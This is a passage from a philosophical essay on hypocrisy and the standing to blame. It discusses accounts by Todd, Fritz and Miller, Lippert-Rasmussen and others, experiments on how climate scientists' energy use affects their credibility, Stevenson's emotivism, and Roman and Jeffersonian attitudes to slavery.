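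In a 2000 essay that Leibowitz quotes, Gerald Dworkin explains why hypocrites lose the standing to blame. Blame moves us because it lowers us in the eyes of someone whose good opinion we value. If Jeff, who cheats himself, thinks less of Kate for cheating, she should think less of him too, and then she has less reason to mind his opinion. Leibowitz finds this plausible as psychology, but it makes standing depend on the listener. If Kate went on admiring Jeff, his reproach would sting just as much, and he would be no less of a hypocrite. The explanation also doesn't cover Jeff fuming about Kate in private, which many philosophers find objectionable too.

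R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that anyone who blames another person takes on a commitment to examine their own conduct. In his view, everyone has an interest in being protected from social disapproval. If Jeff blames Kate for cheating when he has cheated too, he treats her as having lost that protection while acting as if he still has his own. Wallace concluded that Jeff thereby ranks his interests above hers, which violates the equality of persons.

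Todd raises two difficulties for the idea that blaming someone creates a duty to that person to examine your own conduct. First, a man who bullies people seems to have no business being indignant at King Joffrey, a villain in *Game of Thrones*, even though nobody can owe anything to a fictional king. Second, if blame always created this duty, most decent people would break it constantly. Someone whose friend promised to fetch him from the airport and didn't turn up may be annoyed without first checking whether he has ever done the same. If the duty is less strict, a hypocrite might happen to satisfy it.

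Fritz and Miller also appeal to equality, but they look at a person's dispositions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A hypocrite about some rule is disposed to blame others for breaking it but not herself, with no good reason for the difference.
2. Anyone with that disposition rejects, at least implicitly, the impartiality of morality as regards that rule.
3. To reject the impartiality of morality is to reject the equality of persons.
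4. The equality of persons is what gives each of us the right to blame others.
5. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable.
6. So the hypocrite forfeits the right to blame others for breaking that rule.

They support the fifth step with the example of a son who disowns his family and comes back years later to claim his inheritance. He can't appeal to a relationship that he has rejected. The fifth step is the weakest. A man who sincerely believes that all property is theft still has a right to get his bicycle back from whoever took it, even though he rejects the basis of that right and could have given the bicycle away. He would look silly demanding it, and perhaps Jeff also just looks silly blaming others and hasn't lost the right to do so.

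Todd thinks the hypocrite lacks commitment. To have standing to blame, a person must endorse the value that condemns the act and have at least some motivation to uphold it. He compares three shopkeepers who are furious about a shoplifter. Simon shoplifts from other shops. Sebastian keeps setting out to do so, but his car breaks down or the shop is shut. Samuel would love to, but has no car and no suitable shop within walking distance. Todd thinks none of them is entitled to his fury, since only luck separates them. This counts against Fritz and Miller's original definition of hypocrisy, which requires the person to have broken the rule, though their argument needs only the disposition.

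### Where the accounts disagree

These two accounts agree about a repentant offender. Todd discusses Paul, who left his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world, later came back to them, and at 45 is indignant with a young man who is doing the same. Paul is now committed to fidelity and would blame himself just as much, so he regains his standing on both accounts. Todd adds only that Paul can't decently say he doesn't understand how anyone could do such a thing. On Dworkin's view, Paul's standing depends on whether the young man cares what Paul thinks.

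They come apart if we vary what Anna does about meat. In each case below she blames Ben for buying it.

| Anna's conduct | Fritz and Miller | Todd |
|---|---|---|
| She eats it happily and never blames herself | No standing | No standing |
| She eats it, blames herself as much as Ben, and is trying to stop | Standing | Standing |
| She eats none, but never blames her sister, who does, and has no good reason for the exception | No standing | Standing |
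| She eats it, blames herself as much as Ben, and has no wish at all to stop | Standing | No standing |

The last case may be impossible, since it is hard to imagine someone who feels real guilt about her lunches but has no wish to change them. The sister's case is a better test. Fritz and Miller accept that someone who makes unfair exceptions for other people also loses standing to blame, and deny that this is counterintuitive. Todd finds it implausible. He imagines rebuking a colleague, Ellie, for ignoring his e-mails, but not rebuking another colleague who does the same. Ellie's best complaint is that he is using his right to blame unfairly, which assumes he has that right. Similarly, Ben could tell Anna to speak to her sister too, but he could hardly say that her sister's dinners deprive Anna of any right to object to his.

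Todd seems right about the sister, but his own condition is vague. In a review essay, *A Deeper Understanding of Moral Standing*, Fritz and Miller point out that most hypocrites have some motivation to keep the rules they preach. Jeff presumably felt some reluctance to cheat. If a little motivation is enough, he keeps his standing, and if it isn't, the condition needs to specify how much is. Todd also concedes that he can't explain why a lack of commitment should remove the right to blame, and suggests that it may just be a basic moral fact.

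### Bell's doubts

Macalester Bell argued in 2013 that philosophers should stop treating standing, or the right to blame, as a condition on appropriate blame. People blame in petty, mean and arrogant ways, and nobody concludes that they have lost that right. Bell saw no reason to treat hypocrisy differently from these other faults, particularly since we can learn from a hypocrite's reproach. She also worried that if past wrongdoing of the same kind disqualified people from blaming, hardly anyone could blame anyone for lying.

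Fritz and Miller reply that having done the same wrong isn't enough to lose the right to blame. In one of their examples, Nina keeps lying through weakness of will but feels awful every time, and she still has the right to blame other liars. They also say that Bell confuses the value of blame with the right to blame. Jeff's reproach might do Kate a lot of good even if he had no right to make it.

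That distinction is fair, but the two sides disagree less than one might expect. Fritz and Miller accept that blame from someone without standing can be appropriate, all things considered, for instance if staying silent would have dire consequences. Bell accepts that hypocrisy is a moral fault. Both sides would sometimes want Jeff to speak up but would still think badly of him for how he did it.

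### Lippert-Rasmussen's account

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen wrote the first book on the subject, *The Beam and the Mote* (2023). As Fritz and Miller explain, he thinks someone has standing to blame you if she is at liberty to do so and you have a duty to respond, perhaps by apologising. So Kate's retort, if it succeeds, shows that she owes Jeff no apology. The definition fits less well when people complain to third parties, since a man who grumbles to his wife about a colleague doesn't usually give her a duty to join in.

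Lippert-Rasmussen prefers the commitment account to the equality account because of a character he calls the hypercrite. Adrian once stole ten dollars from someone rich and reproaches himself bitterly for it, but he is only slightly critical of Beth, who robbed a poor person of everything. Adrian doesn't treat people equally, so he seems to lose his standing to blame under the equality account, yet surely he may blame Beth. Fritz and Miller answer that the example also counts against the commitment account, since someone so mild about Beth's theft doesn't seem very committed to the rule against stealing. If Adrian is mild only because he is shy, he can keep his standing under both accounts.

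Lippert-Rasmussen admits, like Todd, that he has no satisfying explanation of why commitment matters. But he thinks equality explains why hypocritical blame is wrong when it is. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) later defended the equality account against three challenges.

### Standing as a clue

Yaure (2025), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, argues that standing has no importance of its own. He thinks we challenge a critic's standing because doing so is an easy way to question whether the blame is accurate or proportionate. In one example, a mother berates her daughter for taking a year off university to travel, though the mother did the same at that age. When the daughter points this out, she is suggesting that gap years aren't wrong, and the two may go on to discuss what a university education is for. In another example, a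 couple agree to give up smoking. One partner breaks the agreement without remorse, but demands a grovelling apology when the other later breaks it too. Accusing her of hypocrisy is a way of saying that she is asking for too much.

If Yaure is right, "Who are you to say so?" is often about the moral claim. That fits the gap year case, but it fits Jeff and Kate less well, because neither of them doubts that cheating is wrong or needs to find out how serious it is. Yaure says that once we stipulate that the blame is accurate and proportionate, it is unclear what anyone could learn from a challenge to standing. But Kate may only want Jeff to stop, or to own up as well. Yaure could answer that we judge proportion partly by comparing how someone responds to different wrongs, so Jeff's blame is out of proportion to what he demands of himself. But that would be a fact about Jeff, and it wouldn't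 make Kate's cheating any less serious.

### Refusing to hear the argument

Leibowitz defends a bolder use of facts about the speaker. Offering someone an argument means asking for their time and attention, and he thinks the speaker's conduct can be a good reason to refuse.

Leibowitz gives the example of Jane, who says she has a valid argument that everyone is morally obliged to chop off a toe. Suppose, implausibly, that she is right. People who have never considered the idea aren't to blame for keeping all their toes, because their ignorance is innocent. If Jane offers to explain her argument to someone, he has reason to listen, since it would be good to know if he is doing wrong. But the argument might look sound when it isn't, and he could lose a toe for nothing. Jane may be a clever debater who enjoys tricking people, or she may not have chopped off a toe herself. Leibowitz thinks that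 whether the listener's ignorance stays innocent depends on why he refuses to listen, but doesn't offer a general test for telling good reasons from bad ones.

Leibowitz does defend two reasons students would have had for not spending time on Peter Singer's argument if Singer had given nothing to famine relief. First, they could have suspected his motives, since philosophers need to publish and surprising conclusions attract attention. They would also have known that a skilled philosopher can make a false conclusion look convincing. Second, Singer would have had trouble defending his own principle. It requires people to give only when doing so would sacrifice nothing morally significant, so he could not have cited any weighty reason for keeping his money. He would have had to say that the principle wasn't too demanding and that he didn't follow it. Leibowitz thinks saying this is close to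 self-defeating, and that people needn't spend time on an argument if the person presenting it can't defend the premises.

The toe example is persuasive largely because Jane's conclusion is wildly implausible, acting on it would be irreversible, and nobody else seems to suffer if we ignore her. Suppose instead that Jane, who parks wherever she likes, tells you that the space you use every day is an ambulance bay and that the sign is behind the hedge. You could check in ten seconds. If you don't bother because of how Jane parks, and you block an ambulance the next morning, her parking is no excuse, since you could have read the sign without trusting her.

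Singer's argument is harder to check than a sign, but not nearly hard enough for Leibowitz's excuse to work. Leibowitz himself says that anyone can see it is valid, and that nobody has to take the premises on Singer's word. Deciding whether to accept the general principle could take a student all term, but ten minutes would be enough to see that it deserves some thought. The speaker's failings hardly change that, because on the invented figures used earlier, an ordinary advocate's lapse lowered the chance that her view was true only from 50 per cent to about 47.5.

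The excuse also doesn't last long. If a teacher who gives away a tenth of her salary presents the same six-line argument the following week, the students' objections to the speaker no longer apply. So if Singer had been stingy, the students might have been excused for not listening to him, but not for never considering the question.

Michael Zimmerman's view would excuse the students more readily. According to a book review reposted by Philosophy News, he holds that all blameworthiness goes back to some wrong that a person knowingly did. On this view, which he calls "pretty radical", students who ignored the argument would be blameless unless they knew it was wrong to ignore it, or their ignorance resulted from an earlier wrong they did knowingly. But this would equally excuse a student who stopped listening because he was bored, so the excuse would not depend on what Singer's bank statements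 showed.

### No permission to continue

Suppose Anna has no standing to blame Ben. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, he then owes her no apology and may tell her to drop the subject, but he cannot conclude that he may go on buying the meat. Leibowitz makes the same point about his students. Even if Singer were in no position to criticise them, they could still be to blame for not doing what they were now able to see they ought to do.

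Other people can also make the complaint. The law school and the applicants Kate beat by cheating can complain about her score, whatever Jeff did. Cohen's Nazi subordinate escapes condemnation only from the man who gave the order. The original critic can sometimes regain the right to blame by admitting their own wrong. Todd imagines young people who tell their parents, "you went to parties where there was alcohol when you were young". He thinks they usually mean that drinking at parties isn't really bad, which is a proper defence if it is true. If they admit that it is wrong and object only to their parents saying so, the parents can admit that they were wrong too and still stop their children going.

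## Persuasion and rational belief change

Huemer accepts that the charge of hypocrisy in his dialogue could lead Jefferson to endorse slavery, because people dislike cognitive dissonance and being called hypocrites. But he denies that this would be *rational belief change*, which is a change made because of evidence or arguments about whether the belief is true.

Accusing Jefferson of insincerity because he owned slaves gives him no new facts, since he already knew that he owned them. An onlooker who had read only his speeches could learn this from the accusation. The accusation may therefore give the audience evidence while only putting pressure on Jefferson.

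Huemer mentions a common mistake about probability, in which someone judges that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Suppose a friend proves to you that this is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. You then change your mind and have a reason to. If the friend only laughs at your answer and you switch out of embarrassment, you reach the same correct belief, but the laughter would have worked just as well if your first answer had been right. *Persuasion*, in the sense that contrasts with rational belief change, changes people's opinions in this second way.

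People can also persuade each other of moral truths with bad arguments. In an example from *Tu Quoque?* (2002), a conference paper on "you too" replies, a man says that lying is always wrong. His listener replies that the man must be wrong, because he once lied to a killer who asked him at gunpoint where the intended victim was. The paper concludes that the listener is right, but not for the reason given. The case is a good counterexample because lying to the killer seems permissible, and it would be equally good if the man had panicked and told the truth.

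Strong feeling doesn't by itself make a change of mind irrational. Huemer says animal activists recruit people by showing them what happens on factory farms, and he finds the footage horrible too. Activists no doubt choose the worst footage, but it shows how some of the animals live, and that is what horrifies viewers. Jefferson, by contrast, is ashamed of what somebody called him, and he would feel the same shame if slavery were harmless.

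### Stevenson on reasons and persuasion

The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson drew the line differently in *Ethics and Language* (1944). He was an *emotivist*, meaning he thought people use moral language largely to express their attitudes and influence other people's. One of his rough translations of "This is good" was "I approve of this; do so as well." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Yale denied him tenure, apparently because he concluded in the book that some ethical disputes may have no rational solution, an unwelcome thought during the Second World War.

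Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. For example, John's mother thinks football is dangerous, so she doesn't want him to play. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway, so they share the belief and differ in attitude. Stevenson thought that moral disputes usually involve both kinds, and that a dispute ends when the attitudes agree, even if some of the facts are still in doubt.

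Stevenson was interested in how people change each other's attitudes with words, rather than by force or bribery. He called a method rational if it works by giving reasons, and he counted as a reason any factual statement that a speaker "considers likely to alter attitudes". Such a statement changes the hearer's attitude by first changing what he believes. Persuasion skips this step and relies on the "sheer, direct emotional impact of words", on metaphor, rhythm, tone of voice and gesture. The encyclopedia's example is Martin Luther King's repetition of "I have a dream". Stevenson didn't think persuasion was disreputable. He wrote that people who care about altruism must fight for it with the words "right" and "wrong", or leave those words to their opponents, and that they must also support their use of the words with clear reasons.

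Many remarks about a person count as reasons on this definition. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives several of Stevenson's examples. If someone says that breaking a promise is always wrong, an opponent can point out that the speaker doesn't disapprove at all of many broken promises. The speaker must then deny this or qualify the principle, which makes the argument ad hominem in Locke's sense. If Smith admires a man for his kindness to an elderly friend, Jones can say that the man is after an inheritance. Jones can also attack a moral attitude through its history, by saying that people came to disapprove of sex outside marriage for the sake of children's family life, and that contraception has changed the circumstances.

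When Ben says "You had the chicken on Friday", he gives Anna a reason in Stevenson's sense if he expects the fact to change her attitude. If he only shouts "Hypocrite!", he is using persuasion. In practice he would probably do both, and the insult would add to the fact's effect.

The word "hypocrite" is also open to what Stevenson called *persuasive definition*, which gives a familiar word a new meaning while keeping its emotional force. In his example, Smith says that a friend with little schooling lacks culture. Another man answers that "culture" in the true sense means imaginative sensitivity, which the friend has in abundance. Stevenson wrote that words like this "are prizes". "Hypocrite" is a term of blame, but people redefine it in the same way. When someone uses it for anybody who ever breaks her own principles, it covers people who try hard and sometimes fail, but it sounds as damning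 as when it meant only frauds.

### Drawing the line without moral truth

Stevenson defines a reason very broadly. His colleague Richard Brandt imagined a man who turns against socialised medicine because he realises approving of it would get him expelled from his favourite club. Brandt objected that the emotive theory makes this thought as relevant to the ethics of socialised medicine as any other, although we ordinarily think it is irrelevant.

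Jefferson, like the club member, gives up a moral opinion because holding it has become unpleasant. Huemer can say that the unpleasantness has no bearing on whether the opinion is true. Stevenson can't base his distinction on this, because his theory explains moral judgement without appealing to moral facts.

He replied that calling a reason relevant sometimes means saying that it ought to affect the judgement. Most people would agree that the club ought not to. But anyone who says so is making a value judgement about how people should form their opinions, and Stevenson had set out to describe moral argument without judging it. He could still condemn Jefferson's change of mind, but he would be doing so as a participant in the argument, and his theory would neither support the condemnation nor rule it out.

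In *Moral Arguments*, Philippa Foot (1958) argues that, on this view, a man who gets his facts right and doesn't contradict himself may argue as he chooses, and "He alone says which facts are relevant". She quotes Stevenson's remark that someone who calls certain moral inferences valid is only selecting the ones he is "psychologically disposed" to accept. Two people can then give reasons forever without either being mistaken about what counts as a reason. Jefferson Caplan could say that, for him, a man's slaveholding is relevant to whether slavery is wrong, and nobody could show him that he had misunderstood anything.

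This is a serious problem for Stevenson's theory, though it matters less for many actual arguments than it may seem, because they often involve factual questions, such as whether chickens suffer on factory farms or whether a speaker knows anything about farms. An emotivist can agree with Huemer that Anna's embarrassment is no evidence about either question.

The two philosophers' distinctions also answer different questions, since Stevenson's concerns how a remark influences people and Huemer's concerns whether it should. One of Huemer's arguments against Caplan shows why both are useful. Caplan thinks that pain matters much less in creatures of low intelligence. Huemer imagines an anaesthetist who has run out of painkillers and offers a drug that will make the patient temporarily stupid. The patient will feel everything, but supposedly it won't be so bad. The example is meant to be funny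 and slightly frightening, and some of its effect is persuasion in Stevenson's sense. It also presents a case that Caplan's principle seems to get wrong, and a reader who disliked the tone would still have to deal with that case. Caplan could answer that the patient is normally intelligent, so their pain still counts. By contrast, removing the insult from the charge against Jefferson leaves only a fact about him.

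### A climate scientist's electricity bill

Listeners can have better grounds than the accused for changing their minds, because they may be relying on the speaker's word. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, tested how much a speaker's conduct affects listeners. In May 2017 they recruited 3,646 Americans online and asked each to imagine attending a talk by a leading climate researcher with over 150 publications. He tells the audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport. He also recommends one of six policies, among them a carbon tax, more nuclear power and better public transport.

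An audience member then asks how much energy he uses at home. Some participants, chosen at random, read that he has a modest house, a low bill, a green electricity supplier and efficient appliances. The rest read that he has a large house and a high bill, and that he hasn't switched to a green supplier or bought efficient appliances. About 300 participants read each combination of policy and home energy use.

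Participants later rated the researcher's credibility by agreeing or disagreeing with six statements, and their answers were combined into a score from −1 to +1. The man with the modest house scored 0.51 on average, and the man with the large house scored 0.07. An earlier study by the same team, published in 2016, found scores of 0.55 and 0.00.

These differences are very large, but they don't show that people thought him a worse scientist. Two of the six statements are that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice and that he has good reasons for his behaviour. Anyone who had read the description of the large house carefully should disagree with the first, and probably with the second. If a participant went from strong agreement to strong disagreement on those two alone, the score would fall by 0.67, more than the observed drop of 0.44. The other four statements concern his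 sincerity, his authority on climate science, the quality of his advice and his general credibility. The averages don't show how much each statement contributed to the drop.

Support for the policy he recommended is a better test, because the question doesn't mention him. Attari and colleagues measured it on a five-point scale, and for five of the six policies it was about 0.2 points lower when he had the large house. That is equivalent to one listener in five moving down one step, say from supporting a carbon tax to being neutral about it. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 points and could easily have been chance.

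The listeners weren't experts, and they had only a short paragraph of explanation and his recommendation to go on. If they took the large house as a sign that he didn't think climate change was urgent, they could sensibly give his recommendation less weight. The small result for renewable energy fits this explanation, because people with firm opinions need an expert less. Because support was already high, the result also fits other explanations.

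The carbon tax is harder to explain this way. The version in the study would raise the price of petrol and electricity and lower other taxes by the same total amount. A man with a large house and a high energy bill would probably lose money under it, so he was arguing against his own interest, which is normally a reason to trust someone more. His habits at home are also weak evidence of whether a tax would reduce emissions. He may want the tax because he has noticed that people like him don't change voluntarily. Support for the tax still fell by about as much as support for the other policies.

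The study has some limits. Its participants were more liberal than the country as a whole: about 40 per cent described themselves as liberal or extremely liberal, and 14 per cent as conservative or extremely conservative. They only read about an imaginary talk. Attari and colleagues also report that support for the researcher's policy was 0.4 to 1.0 points higher for each additional point participants gave him on the credibility scale. But participants stated their view of the policy before they rated him, so some may have marked him down because they had just said that they opposed his tax.

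The same caution applies to the most striking figure from the 2016 study. The share of people who intended to save energy at home ranged from under 30 per cent to nearly 90 per cent, depending on how credible they found the researcher. People who already meant to save energy may have liked him better for recommending it. People also reported these intentions minutes after reading a story, and may not keep to them when their homes are cold.

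### Flights and light bulbs

*No One's Perfect*, the study team's account of the work in *Behavioral Scientist*, reports that participants reacted more to a researcher's energy use at home than to flying, although flying adds much more to a researcher's footprint. This suggests that participants were not judging the damage the researcher does to the climate.

This makes sense if people were judging the scientist's sincerity, even though it looks irrational. A scientist may have to fly to conferences for his job, and Attari and colleagues suggest that participants excused flying for this reason. His job doesn't require him to live in a large house, so what he does at home is better evidence of what he cares about, even if it does less harm. Aikin's condition that a lapse must be the speaker's own choice would give the same result.

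Attari and colleagues also tested whether researchers can regain credibility by reforming. In March 2016 they gave 1,772 people one of six descriptions of a researcher who had flown a lot or used a lot of energy at home. In some versions he carried on as before, in some he had made a few changes, and in the rest he had reformed completely. The unreformed researcher had about as little credibility as the high-footprint researchers in the original study, but partial and complete reform both raised his credibility to about the level of the low-footprint ones.

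The partial reformer had only installed efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat at home, whereas the complete reformer had moved to a smaller house, insulated the attic and put solar panels on the roof. Listeners who only wanted to know whether the partial reformer was trying had some evidence that he was. But efficient light bulbs are cheap and save money, and many people who never think about the climate buy them. They are much weaker evidence of conviction than a house move, so it is hard to see why they should restore nearly all of a speaker's credibility.

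Attari and colleagues say that lost credibility "is regained" when the researcher changes his behaviour. But participants learned about his bad habits and his reform in the same short paragraph and rated him afterwards, so none of them lost trust in him and then recovered it. The experiment shows how people judge a man they know to have reformed, but not what happens when an audience has already made up its mind about him.

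Scientific American's *The Truth about Hypocrisy* describes a study closer to this case. In 2007 the psychologists David Rapp and Panayiota Kendeou gave students 24 stories about characters who at first seemed lazy or sloppy and later did something that contradicted this impression. Fewer than half of the readers revised their opinion. Some may have been right not to, since a lazy person can have one energetic afternoon. Still, an advocate exposed by a newspaper will probably recover more slowly than the light bulb example suggests.

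An advocate's conduct can also be direct evidence for what she recommends. Attari and colleagues cite 2018 research by Kraft-Todd and others finding that people who promoted solar panels were much more effective if they had installed panels themselves. Homeowners were right to consider this, because they wanted to know whether the panels were a good purchase, and someone who had bought them knew what they cost and whether the roof leaked. Anna's lunch doesn't give Ben this kind of information about whether it is wrong to buy chicken, because she didn't learn that by eating chicken or avoiding it.

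### Accusing scientists of fraud

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, compared personal attacks with criticism of the evidence. In two experiments, 439 college students and 199 other adults read scientific claims, each accompanied by an attack on the research behind it, an attack on the scientist who made it, or both. They then reported their attitude toward each claim.

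Some of the personal attacks did as much damage as the attacks on the research. Both kinds lowered people's opinion of a claim by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a moderate to fairly large effect. Alleging that the scientist had a conflict of interest was about as damaging as alleging outright fraud. Fradera (2018) reports in *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques of their evidence* that allegations of past bad behaviour made a scientist's claims look suspect whether or not the allegations were directly relevant. Barnes and his co-authors said in a blog post that they would like to see other studies find the same effect, preferably with different materials and methods.

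It isn't surprising, or obviously wrong, that personal attacks had a large effect here. The participants couldn't inspect the data, so they had to rely on the scientist's word. If he had invented his results, his claim had no support, and a flaw in his method could hardly be more damaging.

The equal effect of fraud and conflict of interest looks less rational. A scientist whose sponsor wants a particular answer may still run an honest experiment. An invented example illustrates how much the two effects should differ. Suppose scientists test 200 ideas, half of them true. Honest scientists announce that they have confirmed 80 of the true ideas and, by bad luck, 5 of the false ones, so 94 per cent of their announcements are right. Scientists with a conflict of interest announce that they have confirmed 85 of the true ideas and 20 of the false ones, so 81 per cent are right. Frauds announce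 that they have confirmed all 200, so 50 per cent are right.

These figures apply only if the accusation is correct. People who read an accusation in an experiment or a newspaper know only that someone has made it. A conflict of interest is often a matter of public record, while an accusation of fraud may be malicious. If only 15 in 100 scientists accused of fraud were guilty and the rest were honest, about 81 per cent of the announcements made by accused scientists would be right, the same as for scientists who certainly had a conflict of interest. So people could give the two allegations equal weight and still reason well. To find out whether they did, an experimenter would also have to ask how likely they thought each allegation was to be true.

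Discounting a person's claims because of irrelevant misconduct is harder to defend. If readers trust a geologist's measurements less because of misconduct unrelated to his honesty or his work, they are probably reacting to a general dislike of him, which is weak evidence about whether the measurements are accurate.

All these experiments are about factual claims or practical proposals, where audiences have good reason to rely on experts. No participant read a complete moral argument and then learned that its author didn't live by it. Someone who has Anna's argument in front of him has much less need to rely on her word. If an audience reacted to her as strongly as the participants reacted to the man with the large house, the reaction would be hard to explain as a sensible adjustment of trust.

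### Refusing to look

A charge of hypocrisy can also stop people from considering a question at all. Scientific American describes how such charges divert attention from the strength of a position to the person who holds it. In one of its examples, Amy has seen Al Gore's film about climate change and says we must reduce our carbon footprint. Jim answers that Gore flies in private jets.

Jim attacks Gore, the authority Amy relied on, rather than Amy herself. But the film also presents evidence that other people gathered. Jim may be reasoning well if he trusts Gore a little less and then looks at that evidence, but not if he refuses to consider it.

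Experimenters can easily miss the difference between a participant who trusts a speaker slightly less and one who has stopped thinking about what the speaker said, because both may choose the same number on a five-point scale. Experimenters could tell them apart by giving both the same good evidence from a source unconnected to the speaker. The first should be willing to change his rating, while the second would probably ignore the evidence.

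### When "you first" is a fair answer

People sometimes decide that they needn't do what a hypocrite asks, and in some cases they are right. *Tu Quoque?* describes a seller who demands payment for goods he hasn't delivered. The buyer can accept that people ought to keep their contracts and still refuse to pay, because her duty to pay depended on his delivering. A tenant who turns up his music after weeks of noise from next door can likewise tell his neighbours that the rule against noise has an exception for noise they started. According to the paper, such an answer may be sound and may even end the trouble.

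In these cases, unusually, the speaker's conduct bears directly on the moral claim, because the duty is part of an arrangement between the two people. But Ben's duty to chickens, if he has one, isn't owed to Anna, so she can't release him from it by eating chicken.

Saving energy may be somewhere in between. Many people see it as a burden everyone should share, and they resent carrying more than their part. A listener who hears that the researcher lives in a large, wasteful house might reasonably ask why he should keep his own house cold. One researcher's heating makes no difference to the climate, so this isn't like the undelivered goods, but it may still suggest that even well-informed people aren't doing their share. This concern about fairness could explain some of the drop in people's intentions to save energy, even among those who trusted the researcher completely.

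Governments face the same reaction. The Dutch authorities once placed advertisements telling citizens, "Society? It is you!" According to *Tu Quoque?*, quite a few people were furious because public bodies had been breaking their own safety rules, including those on fire precautions, and several people had died. The anger seems justified, but it wouldn't entitle anyone to break safety rules themselves.

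### What the accused does next

The participants in these studies were all judging somebody else, whereas Huemer's prediction about Jefferson concerns the person under attack. Huemer offers it only as a possibility. Jefferson could remove the conflict by giving up his principle or by freeing his slaves, or he could admit that he was doing wrong and carry on.

People can change their beliefs when those beliefs conflict with their conduct, as in Bastian and colleagues' study of meat-eaters who played down animals' minds. It is easier to change one's view of cows than one's diet. Jefferson would have faced a similar choice, since freeing his slaves would have been enormously expensive, while taking a more favorable view of slavery would have cost him nothing.

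Climate researchers have responded to accusations of hypocrisy by recommending that they follow their own advice more closely. In Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016), Attari says that climate researchers, including herself and her two co-authors, must make strong efforts to reduce their own footprints. This is only a statement of intent, and her reason is that doing so will make their advice more effective. But it shows that an accusation of hypocrisy can move people towards their principle as well as away from it.

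A climate scientist would also find it difficult to talk herself out of an inconvenient belief, as Jefferson did, because she has seen the measurements showing that the planet is warming. Jefferson had no measurements he could check to confirm that slavery was wrong once he began to find that belief inconvenient. If that is the important difference, accusations of hypocrisy should be most dangerous to beliefs that people hold sincerely but can't easily check, including many moral ones.

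The possible responses also need different amounts of justification. Jefferson already believed that slavery was an abomination, so he needed no further evidence to justify freeing his slaves. Telling him "You own slaves" might still have been useful, since people are good at not thinking about such things. But it was almost no evidence that his belief was false, so it would have been unreasonable for him to give up the belief in response. Jefferson Caplan steered him towards doing so by adding that he must really think slavery was fine. An abolitionist could have begun with the same fact and told him to free his slaves.

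Anna can also respond to Ben more thoughtfully. She might ask herself why she wasn't troubled on Friday and find that she doubts whether chickens suffer as much as she has been saying. Ben's remark would then have started a rational inquiry, but she would still have to find out how much chickens suffer, and what she ate on Friday wouldn't help her do that.

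## Societies that condemned a practice and kept it up

Huemer would bet that nearly every society with a horrible practice has had critics like Jefferson, who didn't fully break with it or with the people who took part, but he didn't go through any cases. If he is right, people who applied Caplan's belief premise in the past would often have wrongly concluded that the critics of slavery or duelling didn't mean what they said.

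The conjecture is easy to satisfy, because one person who objects to slavery and still dines with slaveholders is enough, and few people cut themselves off from all their neighbours over anything. A more useful question is what such critics believed, and whether their contemporaries could have inferred it from how they lived.

### What Roman lawyers meant by "contrary to nature"

Roman law is the oldest commonly cited case. The jurist Florentinus defined slavery as an institution that lets one man subject another to his control, "contrary to nature". His definition survives in the Digest, a collection of legal excerpts that the emperor Justinian's lawyers compiled in the 530s. The University of Wisconsin's *Due Process, Equality, and Slavery in Later Roman Law* reprints another excerpt, which states that natural law "regards all men as equal".

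The same collection is full of rules for running a slave society. Scott's translation, *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), includes a ruling by the emperor Antoninus Pius about the slaves of Julius Sabinus, who had fled to the emperor's statue for protection. The governor was to have them sold to someone else if he found that Sabinus had treated them too harshly. But the emperor began by saying the power of masters should "remain unimpaired". Courts could also torture slaves for evidence, even in disputes about money.

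The Roman jurists who called slavery contrary to nature probably believed it, though a Roman who reasoned like Caplan would have concluded that they didn't. But they may not have meant that slavery was wrong. The jurist Ulpian defined natural law as what nature teaches all animals, such as mating and raising young. Everything else came later, under the law that human nations share. Another jurist's list of what came later includes kingdoms, property boundaries, buildings and commerce, which are all unnatural in this sense. An essayist published by the Olin Foundation asks whether keeping pigs is also contrary to natural law, since all pigs were once free, and answers that natural law had no standing in Roman law.

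The phrase may still have carried some criticism. Roman lawyers had a principle of deciding doubtful cases in favour of freedom, which they would hardly have needed if they had found slavery no more objectionable than houses. They also had a justification for slavery. Florentinus explained that generals used to sell their captives instead of killing them, so a slave was someone whose life had been spared. Augustine, writing around 420, held that God had not made anyone a slave by nature, but that slavery was a just punishment for sin and that slaves should serve their masters willingly.

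Later lawyers repeated the formula with no sign of guilt. The same Olin Foundation essay describes a Spanish law code of about 1265 that praised liberty as natural and then regulated slavery without suggesting it was wrong. Rome therefore gives Huemer's conjecture little support. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop who preached that nobody could rightly own another person, is a much clearer ancient critic, but historians know little about how his household lived.

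### Jefferson's reasons

This explanation doesn't fit Jefferson, who plainly meant it when he said slavery was wrong. In 1787 he called it an "abomination" that "must have an end". In an 1809 letter, part of which Huemer gave to his fictional Jefferson, the real Jefferson wrote that superior talent gives no one rights over other people. Isaac Newton was cleverer than others but "was not therefore lord of the person or property of others".

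Thomas Jefferson enslaved more than 610 people over his lifetime, according to *Slavery FAQs*, published by the museum at his plantation, Monticello. He sold more than 110 of them, mainly for financial reasons, and gave another 85 to relatives. He freed two people while he was alive and five in his will. The museum counts only ten people freed, all from one family, even when it includes those he allowed to run away. In 1820 he remarked that a woman who had a child every two years was more profitable than the best man on the farm. He owed $107,000 when he died in 1826. According to the museum, 126 people were auctioned the following year and 30 more in 1829.

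In 1814 Edward Coles, a 27-year-old neighbour, begged Jefferson to devise a plan for gradual emancipation and help put it into effect. In his reply of 25 August, Jefferson said his feelings against slavery had only grown stronger, but he gave several reasons for not doing more. He was 71, and he thought this was work for the young. He said the law didn't allow owners to turn their slaves loose, and selling them would put them in the hands of masters he couldn't control. He also claimed that people brought up in slavery were as incapable as children of looking after themselves. He preferred to free those born after a certain date, educate them and send them abroad. Until then, he advised Coles to keep his slaves, treat them well and campaign for emancipation.

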